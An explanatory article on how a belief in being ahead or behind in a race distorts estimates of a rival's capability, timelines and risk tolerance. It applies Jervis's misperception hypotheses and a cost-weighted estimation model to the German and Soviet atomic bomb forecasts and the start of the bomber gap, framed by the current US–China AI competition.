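# How Believing You Are Ahead or Behind Distorts Estimates of Rivals in AI Competition

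## What it means to misjudge a rival because of one's own standing

Governments and companies that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) have to estimate what a rival can build now, how soon it will build something better, and how much danger its leaders will accept. They often get this wrong because they see only part of a rival's work. Another suspected cause of error is perceived standing, an actor's belief, true or false, about whether it is ahead of or behind the rival. A status distortion is the error that this belief causes in an estimate.

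In the current AI competition, American commentators worry that China is catching up, while Chinese military authors worry that China is behind. In ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile". Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, examined 59 Chinese journal articles and found that many authors were concerned that China's armed forces trail the American ones. In C4ISRNET's *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University described China's open literature as frank about this.

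A leader can rightly fear that its lead is shrinking while a follower rightly sees that it is behind, and the two may be judging different things, such as commercial models and military systems. Their worries contradict each other only if both believe they are behind on the same measure at the same time. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, comes close to documenting such a case. It contrasts a popular Washington narrative that China has already overtaken the United States with the views of Chinese authors, who mostly admire the American lead.

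### Capability, timeline and risk tolerance

Capability is what a rival's best systems can do today. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) divides the question of China's AI capability into the quality of Chinese models, the country's chip production, and its chances of getting advanced models through espionage or open release. A timeline is a date by which the rival will have something it now lacks. Risk tolerance is how great a chance of disaster an actor will accept to win or avoid losing.

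Historians can often settle the first two afterwards, by counting the weapons or noting the date. Risk tolerance is much harder to settle, because outsiders see only what a rival chose, and a reckless leader may make the same choice as a cautious one who thought the danger was small. An estimate of a rival's risk tolerance can also become true because people act on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold. If China did then race, someone checking the American belief ten years later would judge it correct, even if it was wrong when it was formed.

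The simple hypotheses are that actors who believe they are ahead (frontrunners) underestimate their rivals, and that actors who believe they are behind (underdogs) overestimate theirs.

An actor judges its standing by comparing its own level with its estimate of the rival's level, so the estimate helps to produce the perceived standing. Suppose that two rivals are both at level 100, and that each knows its own level but guesses the other's with some random error. An actor that guesses 120 will conclude that it is behind, and one that guesses 80 will conclude that it is ahead. Actors that believe they are behind will therefore have overestimated their rivals, and those that believe they are ahead will have underestimated them, even though the errors were random and perceived standing did not cause them. A correlation between perceived standing and errors about rivals is therefore not, by itself,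 evidence that standing distorts estimates. The evidence has to come from cases where the belief about standing had some other source, such as a long history of leading or a failure in one's own programme.

### Signed error

Testing the hypotheses requires a measure that shows the direction of an error. Signed error compares the estimate with the value later established, as a ratio for quantities and as a difference in months for dates.

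Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, reports that a December 1957 National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. The true figure was four, so the upper estimate was 125 times the actual number. In the same period, the agencies moved up their expected date of first deployment to 1958 or 1959, roughly two to three years before the actual deployment in 1961.

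The estimate of 500 missiles was the top of a range, so the ratio of 125 measures the error in the highest estimate, not in the analysts' best guess. A small true value also inflates the ratio. If there had been eight missiles instead of four, the ratio would have halved, but the estimate would still have been too high by almost as many missiles. An ordinary average doesn't work for ratios. If one estimate is double the truth and another is half of it, the errors should cancel out, but the average of the two ratios is 1.25. The square root of their product gives the correct average, 1.

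### Jervis on misperception

The framework for asking why an estimate went wrong comes from *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), in which the American political scientist Robert Jervis proposed fourteen hypotheses about how decision-makers misread other states. The first is that people fit incoming information into the theories they already hold, especially when it is ambiguous. Jervis drew on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, whose subjects took longer to recognise playing cards whose colour was wrong for their suit, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards.

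None of Jervis's fourteen hypotheses is about being ahead or behind, but a belief about standing is one of the expectations that can shape how officials read evidence. An official who expects the rival to trail will tend to read an ambiguous report of a breakthrough as a bluff or a copy, while one who expects the rival to lead will tend to read it as confirmation of that lead. Jervis was also writing about intentions, which are harder to measure than missile counts or test scores, so his hypotheses should fit estimates of risk tolerance better than estimates of capability.

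Two of Jervis's arguments complicate the simple hypotheses. He doubted that wishful thinking is as common as people suppose, because expectations seem to win out when they conflict with desires. If so, a frontrunner underestimates rivals because it is used to leading, and wanting to lead would not be enough. His eighth hypothesis is that decision-makers generally see other states as more hostile than they are, which would raise both frontrunners' and underdogs' estimates of a rival's aggressiveness.

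Jervis's 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, tests ideas about misperception against European history of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Jervis was also reluctant to call an error a distortion. He pointed out that Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action into a prior theory just as Neville Chamberlain did, and that Churchill's theory happened to be right. The wrong view may even have had more evidence behind it at the time. The same caution applies to anyone who judges old estimates already knowing how events turned out.

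### Other reasons for a wrong estimate

Several ordinary causes can produce the errors that the simple hypotheses predict.

In a worst-case estimate, the estimator deliberately picks a value above the most likely one because underestimating seems more harmful than overestimating. Garthoff describes this as a habit of American intelligence analysts studying the Soviet Union, who thought an underestimate could lead to defeat but an overestimate would lead only to "over insurance".

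Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival will decide or build as one's own side would. Jervis cites the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper's account of Chamberlain, who wanted peace and could not believe that Hitler was fundamentally different. Trevor-Roper explains this by social background, but Jervis objects that many prominent Britons of the 1930s do not fit that explanation. The direction of the error depends on the estimator's own conduct, so a cautious government will underestimate a reckless rival's risk tolerance, while a government already running a crash programme will tend to believe its rival is running one too.

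Organisations also have a stake in the conclusions they reach. Jervis observed that the CIA would lose its special place in government if espionage stopped mattering, and he was not surprised that it interpreted the world in a way that kept espionage important. The missile estimates show the same pattern, with the Air Force's consistently higher than those of the Army and Navy. National standing alone cannot explain these differences, because all three services belonged to the same country.

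Even an unbiased estimator can misjudge a rival that deceives. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, the AI expert Missy Cummings argues that an adversary can fake AI advances fairly easily and so lure others into chasing abilities that may not exist. Rivals can raise others' estimates of them by boasting, or lower those estimates by hiding their best work.

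The last cause is thin evidence. A nuclear test is a physical event that others can detect, whereas *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that claims about AI are hard to verify, partly because developers have a history of concealing how much of the work humans did. Outsiders can test a model that its developer has released, but in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec warned that China also runs models that are not public, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than comparisons suggest. Thin evidence alone makes errors bigger, but whether people overestimate or underestimate a rival depends on what they expect or on how much harm they would suffer by missing a rival's progress.

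### When a high estimate is not a mistake

Jervis argued that officials who overestimate hostility might not serve their own values by correcting the habit, because they must weight the probability of each error by the harm it would do. This argument can also be stated formally.

Let $X$ be the rival's true level and $e$ the estimate on which a government acts. Each unit of underestimation costs $c_u$ and each unit of overestimation costs $c_o$. Now raise $e$ by one small unit. If the rival's true level is higher, which has probability $P(X > e)$, the change saves $c_u$. If it is not, the change wastes $c_o$. Raising the estimate pays as long as $c_u P(X > e)$ is larger than $c_o P(X \le e)$, so the cheapest estimate is the point where the two are equal:

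$$P(X \le e) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

The right-hand side is a quantile of the estimator's own beliefs. It is the median if overestimating and underestimating are equally bad, and the 90th percentile if underestimating is nine times as bad as overestimating.

Suppose an analyst thinks a rival has between 0 and 100 units of some weapon, with every number equally likely. Suppose also that the loss is 9 for each unit the analyst underestimates and 1 for each unit overestimated. The expected loss is 125 if the analyst plans for the median, 50, and 45 if the analyst plans for 90. Planning for 90 is therefore the better choice, even though 90 will usually be an overestimate.

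Thin evidence raises the planning figure further. If beliefs about a rival follow a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the 90th percentile is about 113. With a standard deviation of 40, it is about 151, although the most likely value is still 100. Poor intelligence therefore justifies higher planning figures even if no one believes the rival is stronger.

This defence has limits. An estimator with sound beliefs who always used the 90th percentile would underestimate about one time in ten. One who underestimated only once in a hundred would be acting as if underestimating were 99 times as bad as overestimating, and should have to argue for that ratio. It is also easy to set the harm of overestimating, $c_o$, too low. Garthoff complains that American estimators hardly ever recognised that Soviet forces might be partly a reaction to American ones. *Safety Features for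 a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly argues that leaders who falsely believe they are in an AI arms race may take risks that make catastrophe more likely. In the 9-to-1 case, tripling $c_o$ lowers the justified estimate from the 90th percentile to the 75th.

It also matters who adds the margin. Garthoff thought policymakers should choose whether to plan for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, but that intelligence officers sometimes made that choice for them by hedging. A minister who mistakes a hedged estimate of 90 for a best guess may then add a second margin.

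Standing can also change how much an actor would be harmed by underestimating a rival. An underdog that could not recover from another setback may have a higher $c_u$ than a frontrunner whose lead can absorb surprises. The underdog's planning figures would then be higher even if both actors held identical beliefs about the rival, and the simple hypothesis would look confirmed although neither had misperceived anything. Comparing the actors' most likely values, where the records preserve them, avoids this problem.

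### Three tests

Three questions help separate status distortion from the other causes of misjudgment in each historical case. Did the estimate change when the estimator's standing changed? Did estimators with the same evidence but different standing disagree? Did estimators revise their estimates when they got new evidence?

| Cause of the error | Standing changes, evidence about the rival does not | Same evidence, different standing | New evidence arrives |
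|---|---|---|---|
| Status distortion | Estimate moves | Estimates differ | Slow revision, slowest against the existing belief |
| Worst-case estimating | Moves only if the cost of a miss changes | Differ only if costs differ | Planning figure falls as uncertainty narrows |
| Mirror-imaging | Moves only if one's own plans change | Differ only if plans differ | Slow revision |
| Organisational interest | Little change | Differences follow budgets and missions | Slow where revision threatens a budget |
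| Deception | No change | No consistent difference | Quick revision once someone exposes the trick |
| Thin evidence | No change | No consistent difference | Quick revision |

The most direct test is whether an actor's estimate of a rival shifts when the actor's own standing changes. This is also the hardest test to run cleanly, because events that change standing usually provide information about the rival too. For example, a rival's public success is a good reason to raise one's estimate of that rival. The best cases are successes or failures in the actor's own programme, which tell it little about anyone else.

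Comparing estimators who share evidence avoids that difficulty, but groups that differ in standing, such as two allied governments or a leading and a trailing company, usually also differ in interests and costs. A disagreement between them suggests status distortion only once those other differences are accounted for.

For the test of new evidence, Jervis offers the useful rule of deciding before events what would count against a belief, because otherwise almost anything can seem to support it. In 1940 British and Norwegian officials expected German ships to break out into the Atlantic. When they detected the ships heading towards Norway, they took this as confirmation, although the first part of the route was the same for an invasion. So an estimator who holds firm against evidence that fits both views has not failed the test. Jervis also thought that people explain away contrary information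 more easily when it comes piece by piece. A better test is therefore how long estimators took to change their figure after receiving a large body of evidence that fit only one view.

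## The atomic bomb, 1939–1949: the feared German lead and the early Soviet test

In the 1940s American scientists and officials had to estimate how close two rivals were to building an atomic bomb. Until 1944 the rival was Germany, and many of them believed it was ahead, but it never built a bomb. From August 1945 the rival was the Soviet Union, and the United States was the only country with the bomb. Most of them then made the opposite error and expected the first Soviet bomb years later than it arrived.

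The simple hypotheses predict this reversal, but the reversal alone can't show that perceived standing caused the errors. The rival changed at the same time, and Germany and the Soviet Union differed in science, industry and access to uranium.

### Why the Allies feared a German bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, which Otto Hahn and Lise Meitner discovered in 1938. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, a physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt urging an American atomic project. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) quotes the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg as saying that Szilard saw no reason why Germany could not stay ahead, since German scientists had achieved fission first.

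The fear had some basis. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that the German Army Ordnance Office took over uranium research in September 1939 and released drafted physicists from military service to work on it. According to a Deutsches Museum account of the historian Mark Walker's work, Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1941 that atomic bombs were feasible and that Germans were working on them.

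*When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) shows from memos of the time that American alarm about a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, whose Chicago laboratory would start the first nuclear reactor in December, wrote to Vannevar Bush, a senior official overseeing the atomic work. Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. He based this estimate on the American schedule and assumed the Germans had a head start. He had no intelligence about the German project, and the same memo called for more work to get some.

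Germany never built a bomb, so the exact error in Compton's estimate of 1943 can't be measured. The estimate was at least sixteen months too early, counting from the end of 1943 to the German surrender in May 1945. In June 1942, German physicists told their government that a bomb would take at least three to five years. By that forecast, Compton was two to four years too early.

Alarm about a German bomb rose as the Americans grew more confident in their own project, because they assumed that if they could build a bomb, the Germans could too. That looks more like mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival resembles oneself, than an effect of perceived standing. If perceived standing had driven the estimate, good news from American laboratories should have made the Germans look less far ahead. Wellerstein also points out that the fear helped Compton, who wanted the American programme to move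 faster.

### Germany's decision of 1942

Germany gave up on a crash programme at almost exactly the time Compton most feared one. Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* describes how a review of the uranium research in the winter of 1941–42 made clear that Germany could not build atomic bombs in time to influence the war. The army then handed the project to the Reich Research Council, which ran civilian research for the war effort.

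Germany's decision not to build a bomb doesn't seem to have come from ignorance. Heisenberg lectured senior research officials on bomb physics in February 1942, and the text in Heisenberg and Cassidy's *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (1995) shows that he understood how to obtain the explosive material. In June the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources at hand, according to the introduction to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Belfield puts the forecast at three to four years and gives two more reasons for the decision. Raw materials and manpower were short, and Heisenberg could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere.

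Belfield attributes the decision to Hitler, but the Nuclear Museum reports that Speer was reluctant even to raise the bomb with Hitler without clear results to show. Who made the decision is therefore less certain than when it was made.

Historians also disagree about what the German scientists were doing. Wellerstein describes a modest research effort on reactors, while Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, insists that it was a nuclear weapons programme and that the team knew what it was doing. But no one in this dispute describes an industrial effort. The Germans never achieved a chain reaction and had no method of enriching uranium.

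### How the fear outlasted the evidence

By the end of 1943 the British had concluded, before the Americans did, that the German bomb project was going nowhere, and they told the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. They had better networks in Germany than the Americans, including Paul Rosbaud, a spy at a scientific publishing house. They could track Heisenberg's movements surprisingly easily, and they saw no sign of industrial construction.

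General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in his January 1944 reply that German use of an atomic weapon was unlikely, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" while any evidence pointed the other way. Worst-case estimates are rarely documented this clearly. Groves's best guess matched the British one, and he differed only in what he thought it was safe to plan for.

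In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few selected congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". This doesn't strictly contradict Groves, since Germany could have been racing and losing, but the congressmen heard a planning assumption as though it were a best guess. In June Stimson met some of them again and spoke of the race in the past tense, and Bush told them that the Americans were "probably now well ahead", partly because of the bombing of German industry.

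The physical proof came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. They seized documents, inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the Allies had captured the German materials and scientists in spring 1945.

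Counting from June 1942, the British took about eighteen months to correct their estimates of the German program, the Alsos mission took twenty-nine months, and Groves took almost three years. Wellerstein thinks the uncertainty was convenient for Groves because the chance of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, left the project after learning that Germany was not ahead. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he reasons that if the Americans were taking so long, the fear that Germany would get there first was groundless. Compton had also judged Germany by American progress, but at a time when that progress seemed fast.

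Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, under orders not to discuss why he was leaving. Some scientists who had joined because of Germany told Rotblat that they stayed because they were curious whether the theory would work. Others stayed because they hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or because they worried about their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work.

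### Whether the Manhattan Project was a mistaken sprint

Belfield argues that the Manhattan Project, a crash programme or "sprint" that took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year, rested on a mistake. The scientists who pushed for it thought they were racing Hitler, but after 1942 they weren't. Belfield thinks its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade, and warns people who believe they are in a race to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they start a sprint of their own.

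One reader replied that this was hindsight. In 1941, the reader argued, nobody could rule out that a murderous regime would get the bomb first, and the right response to such uncertainty was to weigh the possible outcomes. Belfield mostly agreed, and the essay had already said that the scientists were arguably right to begin, given what they knew. The same argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concedes more, saying that with such limited intelligence the scientists were "surely right" to sprint in 1942.

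The evidence available in 1941 favours the case for starting a bomb programme. Germany had an army project, its leading physicist thought bombs were feasible, and the review that ended German hopes of a bomb was not yet finished. Wellerstein judges that the United States and Germany were in similar positions up to 1942, so it was not wrong to say in 1941 that Germany might be building a bomb. Even a small probability was enough to justify starting, because missing a German bomb would have been much worse than running an unnecessary programme.

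Belfield's argument is much stronger for 1944. A hedge should shrink as the danger becomes less likely, but the Manhattan Project didn't. Another reader of the essay described this as a separate danger, that people who have invested heavily in a race will not leave it when they learn that their rival has stopped. Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than never starting one.

But by then the project's leaders had other uses for the bomb, so the project's survival doesn't show that they still overestimated Germany. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

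The estimate of a decade is hard to assess because it depends on a plausible but untestable guess that the United States would not have spent so much on a bomb in peacetime. A third reader objected to the choice of cases. Belfield's two main examples are both overestimates of a rival, and the essay only briefly mentions that American officials later underestimated the Soviet Union.

### Farm Hall

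Wellerstein reports that when the Germans stopped treating the bomb as a priority, they also thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed in building one. In July 1945 the Allies interned ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded them. The recordings include the evening of 6 August, when the scientists heard about Hiroshima.

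The German scientists did not at first believe the news of the atomic bomb. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word "uranium" and, when told it had not, said the weapon had "nothing to do with atoms", according to further extracts in Physics Today (1995). Hahn had thought a bomb impossible for another twenty years. Only the official broadcast at nine o'clock convinced the group.

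Heisenberg also recalled that a year earlier, after a rumour that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, he was asked whether this was possible. He said no "with complete conviction". This was correct in 1944, since the first American test was still a year away.

None of the ten boasted of having been ahead, but they do seem to have been sure that nobody else was. David Cassidy's introduction to the 1942 lecture describes German scientists working day and night in the last weeks of the war for something they didn't know the Allies had already achieved. They had seen some evidence of American interest but apparently never put it together. Hahn had noticed it in papers that American colleagues sent until 1940, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker remembered a letter that year from a man who was separating isotopes with General Electric. Separating isotopes is one way to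 make bomb material, because it concentrates the rare uranium-235 that a uranium bomb needs.

The scientists' remarks suggest that their disbelief came from mirror-imaging, although complacency about a rival would also explain it. They had found that Germany could not build the bomb and assumed that no other country could. Paul Harteck said that the American workforce was a hundred times larger than theirs. Heisenberg said that they would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask their government for 120,000 men. Deception may also have played a part, because Erich Bagge complained that Goudsmit had "led us up the garden path", and Heisenberg agreed.

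The explanations the physicists offered later that night are less trustworthy than their disbelief at dinner, which came before anyone had a reputation to protect. Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because they hadn't wanted to succeed, and Hahn answered, "I don't believe that".

That night, Hahn and Heisenberg discussed whether the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Heisenberg thought that Soviet physicists such as Lev Landau could, since it was not very difficult once one knew about fission. Hahn thought that the Americans and British were far better at separating isotopes. Most American officials would have agreed with Hahn.

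### American forecasts of a Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects American predictions of when this would happen, which varied very widely.

Between September and November 1945, Groves gave three different estimates of how long the Soviets would need to build an atomic bomb. In September he allowed them three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if they made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a peacetime pace, which Gordin reads as a forecast of ten years. In October he told the House of Representatives it would take five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate it would take fifteen to twenty years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy, and more likely twenty.

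The table gives the error of each main forecast, and a plus sign means the forecast date was too late. "Mid-1953" means 1 July 1953, and forecasts given as a number of years run from the day they were made.

| Forecaster and date | Expected first bomb | Signed error in years |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, September 1945 | 1953 to 1955 | +4.1 to +6.1 |
| Groves, October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 | +1.1 to +16.1 |
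| Szilard, October 1945 | 1951 | +2.1 |
| Groves, November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | +11.3 to +16.3 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg, December 1945 | 1947 | −1.7 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists, 1946 | 1951 | about +2 |
| CIA, October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | +0.3 to +4.3 |
| Compton, May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | +2.7 or more |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee, July 1948 | January 1951 | +1.3 |
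| CIA, July 1948 | mid-1953 | +3.8 |
| CIA, 20 September 1949 | mid-1953 | +3.8 |

Senator Vandenberg was the only one who expected the Soviet bomb too soon, and within six months he had changed his estimate to "five years". Compton told a reporter that it would not be surprising if the Soviets took until 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". At a security hearing six years later, he called this a bad guess.

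The CIA had more evidence every year, but its forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the wording of these forecasts changed. In October 1946, the agency's analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, they doubted that the Soviets could build one before 1953. In July 1948, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) described mid-1950 as "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The analysts repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

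An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test over the North Pacific on 3 September. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible explanation. Yet on 20 September, three weeks after the test, CIA analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the date for the first Soviet bomb. President Harry Truman announced the test three days later. Burr (2009), who edited the documents for the National Security Archive, blames the analysts' isolation from scientific intelligence. It seems that nobody had told them about the debris, so they were probably not refusing to believe the evidence.

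Other parts of the government had taken the chance of an early test more seriously. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a way to detect foreign tests and so avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". A basic detection network, which served as a hedge in case the forecasts were wrong, was running by the spring of 1949 and detected the first Soviet test later that year.

After the Soviet test, the CIA chose the more favorable measure of its error. Its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the estimate had been off by "a few months". That was roughly true of the CIA's earliest possible date, mid-1950, which was ten months late. Senator Brian McMahon then read out the CIA's most probable date, which was almost four years late. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), dated 25 October, again compared the test only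 with mid-1950.

Mid-1950 was supposed to be a safe limit, the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, but it was still too late. According to a State Department note that accompanied the July 1949 estimate, military planners used these reports and preferred to err on the side of caution, so the analysts had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly.

### Why the forecasts were late

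Uranium was the main technical reason for the late forecasts of a Soviet bomb. Groves's organisation had gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, a closely guarded secret. Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to forecast a later Soviet bomb, and knowledge of the uranium monopoly helps to explain why. The shortage was real and did slow the Soviets down, so Groves was not simply being arrogant.

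CIA analysts relied on the same reasoning, even after strong evidence against it arrived. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons a year. Refiners could use calcium this pure to extract uranium metal from ore, and so much of it had no non-nuclear use. Shipping papers then showed rail cars of it leaving for a known Soviet uranium plant. Analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

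In their June 1947 report, they rejected this conclusion. They wrote that although the calcium pointed to two plutonium-producing reactors, the Soviets' estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size. They concluded that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. They then assumed, as the worst case, that the Soviets would go on at the American pace, which gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date. The pace was reasonable, but this date was four months too late because they had the starting point wrong.

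In July 1948 the CIA accepted that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets would have in 1955, but did not change its estimate of when they would build their first.

Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who worked on the problem, blamed the failure on hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts had scientific backgrounds, trusted geological surveys, and were not used to weighing spies' reports. They resisted evidence that fitted only one view, as one would expect from status distortion. But their belief was about ore, and they might have held it just as firmly if their own country had been behind.

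They also focused on the wrong route to plutonium. In their July 1949 estimate, they had definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, one of the materials that can control a reactor, but not even rumours of suitable graphite, which is another. They added that they could not dismiss a graphite reactor. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* confirms that the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor.

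Espionage partly explains why the forecasts were too late. Soviet agents had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Burr credits them with saving the Soviets a year or two. By that estimate, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951 without spies. The British forecast of a test in January 1951 would then have been about right, Szilard's at most a little over a year too late, and the CIA's forecast of mid-1953 still two to three years too late. Groves knew more than anyone about the spying but seems not to have taken it into account. The CIA denied until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained anything from it.

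The remaining reason was a low opinion of Soviet industry. Houghton (2014), in *Industrial Hubris*, found notes of what American industrialists told Groves in May and June 1945. A DuPont official said that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let machinery "pound itself to death". The vice president of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant for separating uranium by gas diffusion. Groves's confidence grew with each meeting. In 1948 he told readers of the Saturday Evening Post that the Soviets could not build a bomb in under ten years even with the complete American blueprints. Truman thought they would never build one.

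Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, told Groves that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, where the Americans made their plutonium, if they already had the basic plans. Four or five years from June 1945 is June 1949 to June 1950, and the first Soviet test was in August 1949. The Soviets used plutonium, and their spies had given them a good deal of help. Carpenter was estimating the time to build a plant, not a bomb, so his accuracy was partly luck, but his estimate was a better guide than twenty years.

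### Who forecast better, and why

The physicists generally made better estimates than the generals and officials. Gordin's explanation is that many of them had known Soviet physicists between the wars and thought them as able as the scientists at Los Alamos. They also saw the bomb as a physics problem, whereas Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, saw it as a construction problem. Gordin gives the physicists little credit for their better estimates, because the difficulties Groves foresaw were the ones that slowed the Soviets most.

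The CIA's memorandum of July 1948 records that Air Force intelligence agreed with an estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. This casts doubt on the claim in Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) that the US Air Force was the one institution that got the date right. However, Gordin reports that the Air Force favoured early dates and the Navy later ones, and explains this by their interests. An early Soviet bomb made the Air Force's bombers more important, while the Navy feared becoming obsolete.

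Repetition made many of the forecasts worse. Gordin points out that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Each year they repeated it made the forecast another year too late, so the error grew from about a year in August 1945 to five years by the day of the test. They could keep saying it partly because few specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile.

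The American lead alone can't explain why forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied so much. Szilard and Groves were both American citizens and spoke six weeks apart, yet their forecasts differed by as much as fourteen years. Groves was also gathering low opinions of Soviet industry before the first American test in July 1945, so the American monopoly on the bomb did not create them.

Houghton calls Groves's mistake a classic case of mirror-imaging, and Groves did assume that the Soviets would have to do everything the American way. But a forecast based only on the American experience would have been nearly right. The Americans took three and a half years, and the same period counted from August 1945 ends in February 1949, six months before the Soviet test.

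Groves overestimated how long the Soviets would need because he started from the American timetable and added too much time for Soviet backwardness. Three years earlier, Compton had started from the American timetable and subtracted a year for a German head start. If believing they were ahead or behind distorted either man's estimate, it did so through these adjustments. Some adjustment was reasonable in both cases, since German physics was strong and the war had wrecked much of Soviet industry. According to Gordin, Groves added far too much because he assessed the Soviet economy under normal conditions. Joseph Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first, and could strip factories from Eastern Europe to build it.

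## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955–1961

American intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, then overestimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would build to deliver such weapons. In the mid-1950s they forecast a large fleet of Soviet bombers able to reach the United States, and from 1957 a large force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents in about half an hour. Politicians and journalists called these supposed Soviet leads the bomber gap and the missile gap, but the United States had far more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union and never had fewer ICBMs.

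### The bomber gap

In July 1955 Western military attachés watched an air show at Tushino, near Moscow, and counted the new Bison jet bombers. O'Daly (2016), in *Living in the Shadow*, writes that ten Bisons flew past several times to make the fleet look much larger, and that the Soviet Union still had only ten in 1956. In the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that American analysts combined the count with guesses about output based on the floor area of Soviet aircraft factories.

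Garthoff reports that American estimates from 1955 to 1957 projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers to refuel other aircraft in flight, so the projections were about five times too high. The tanker estimate was even further off. In 1954 the agencies forecast up to 850 by 1959, but the Soviet Union acquired about 70.

The Air Force had supplied the bomber projections, and the CIA at first accepted them. CIA analysts then studied Soviet aircraft factories, partly using photographs from the U-2 spy plane, and concluded that the factories could not be making so many bombers. By 1958 the agencies had dropped the idea of a bomber gap.

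When the predicted Soviet bombers did not appear, American analysts kept the belief behind the prediction. Kaplan said that nearly everyone in American intelligence assumed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. Analysts therefore decided that the Soviets must be spending the money on missiles, and they forecast 500 of them, the same number they had forecast for bombers.

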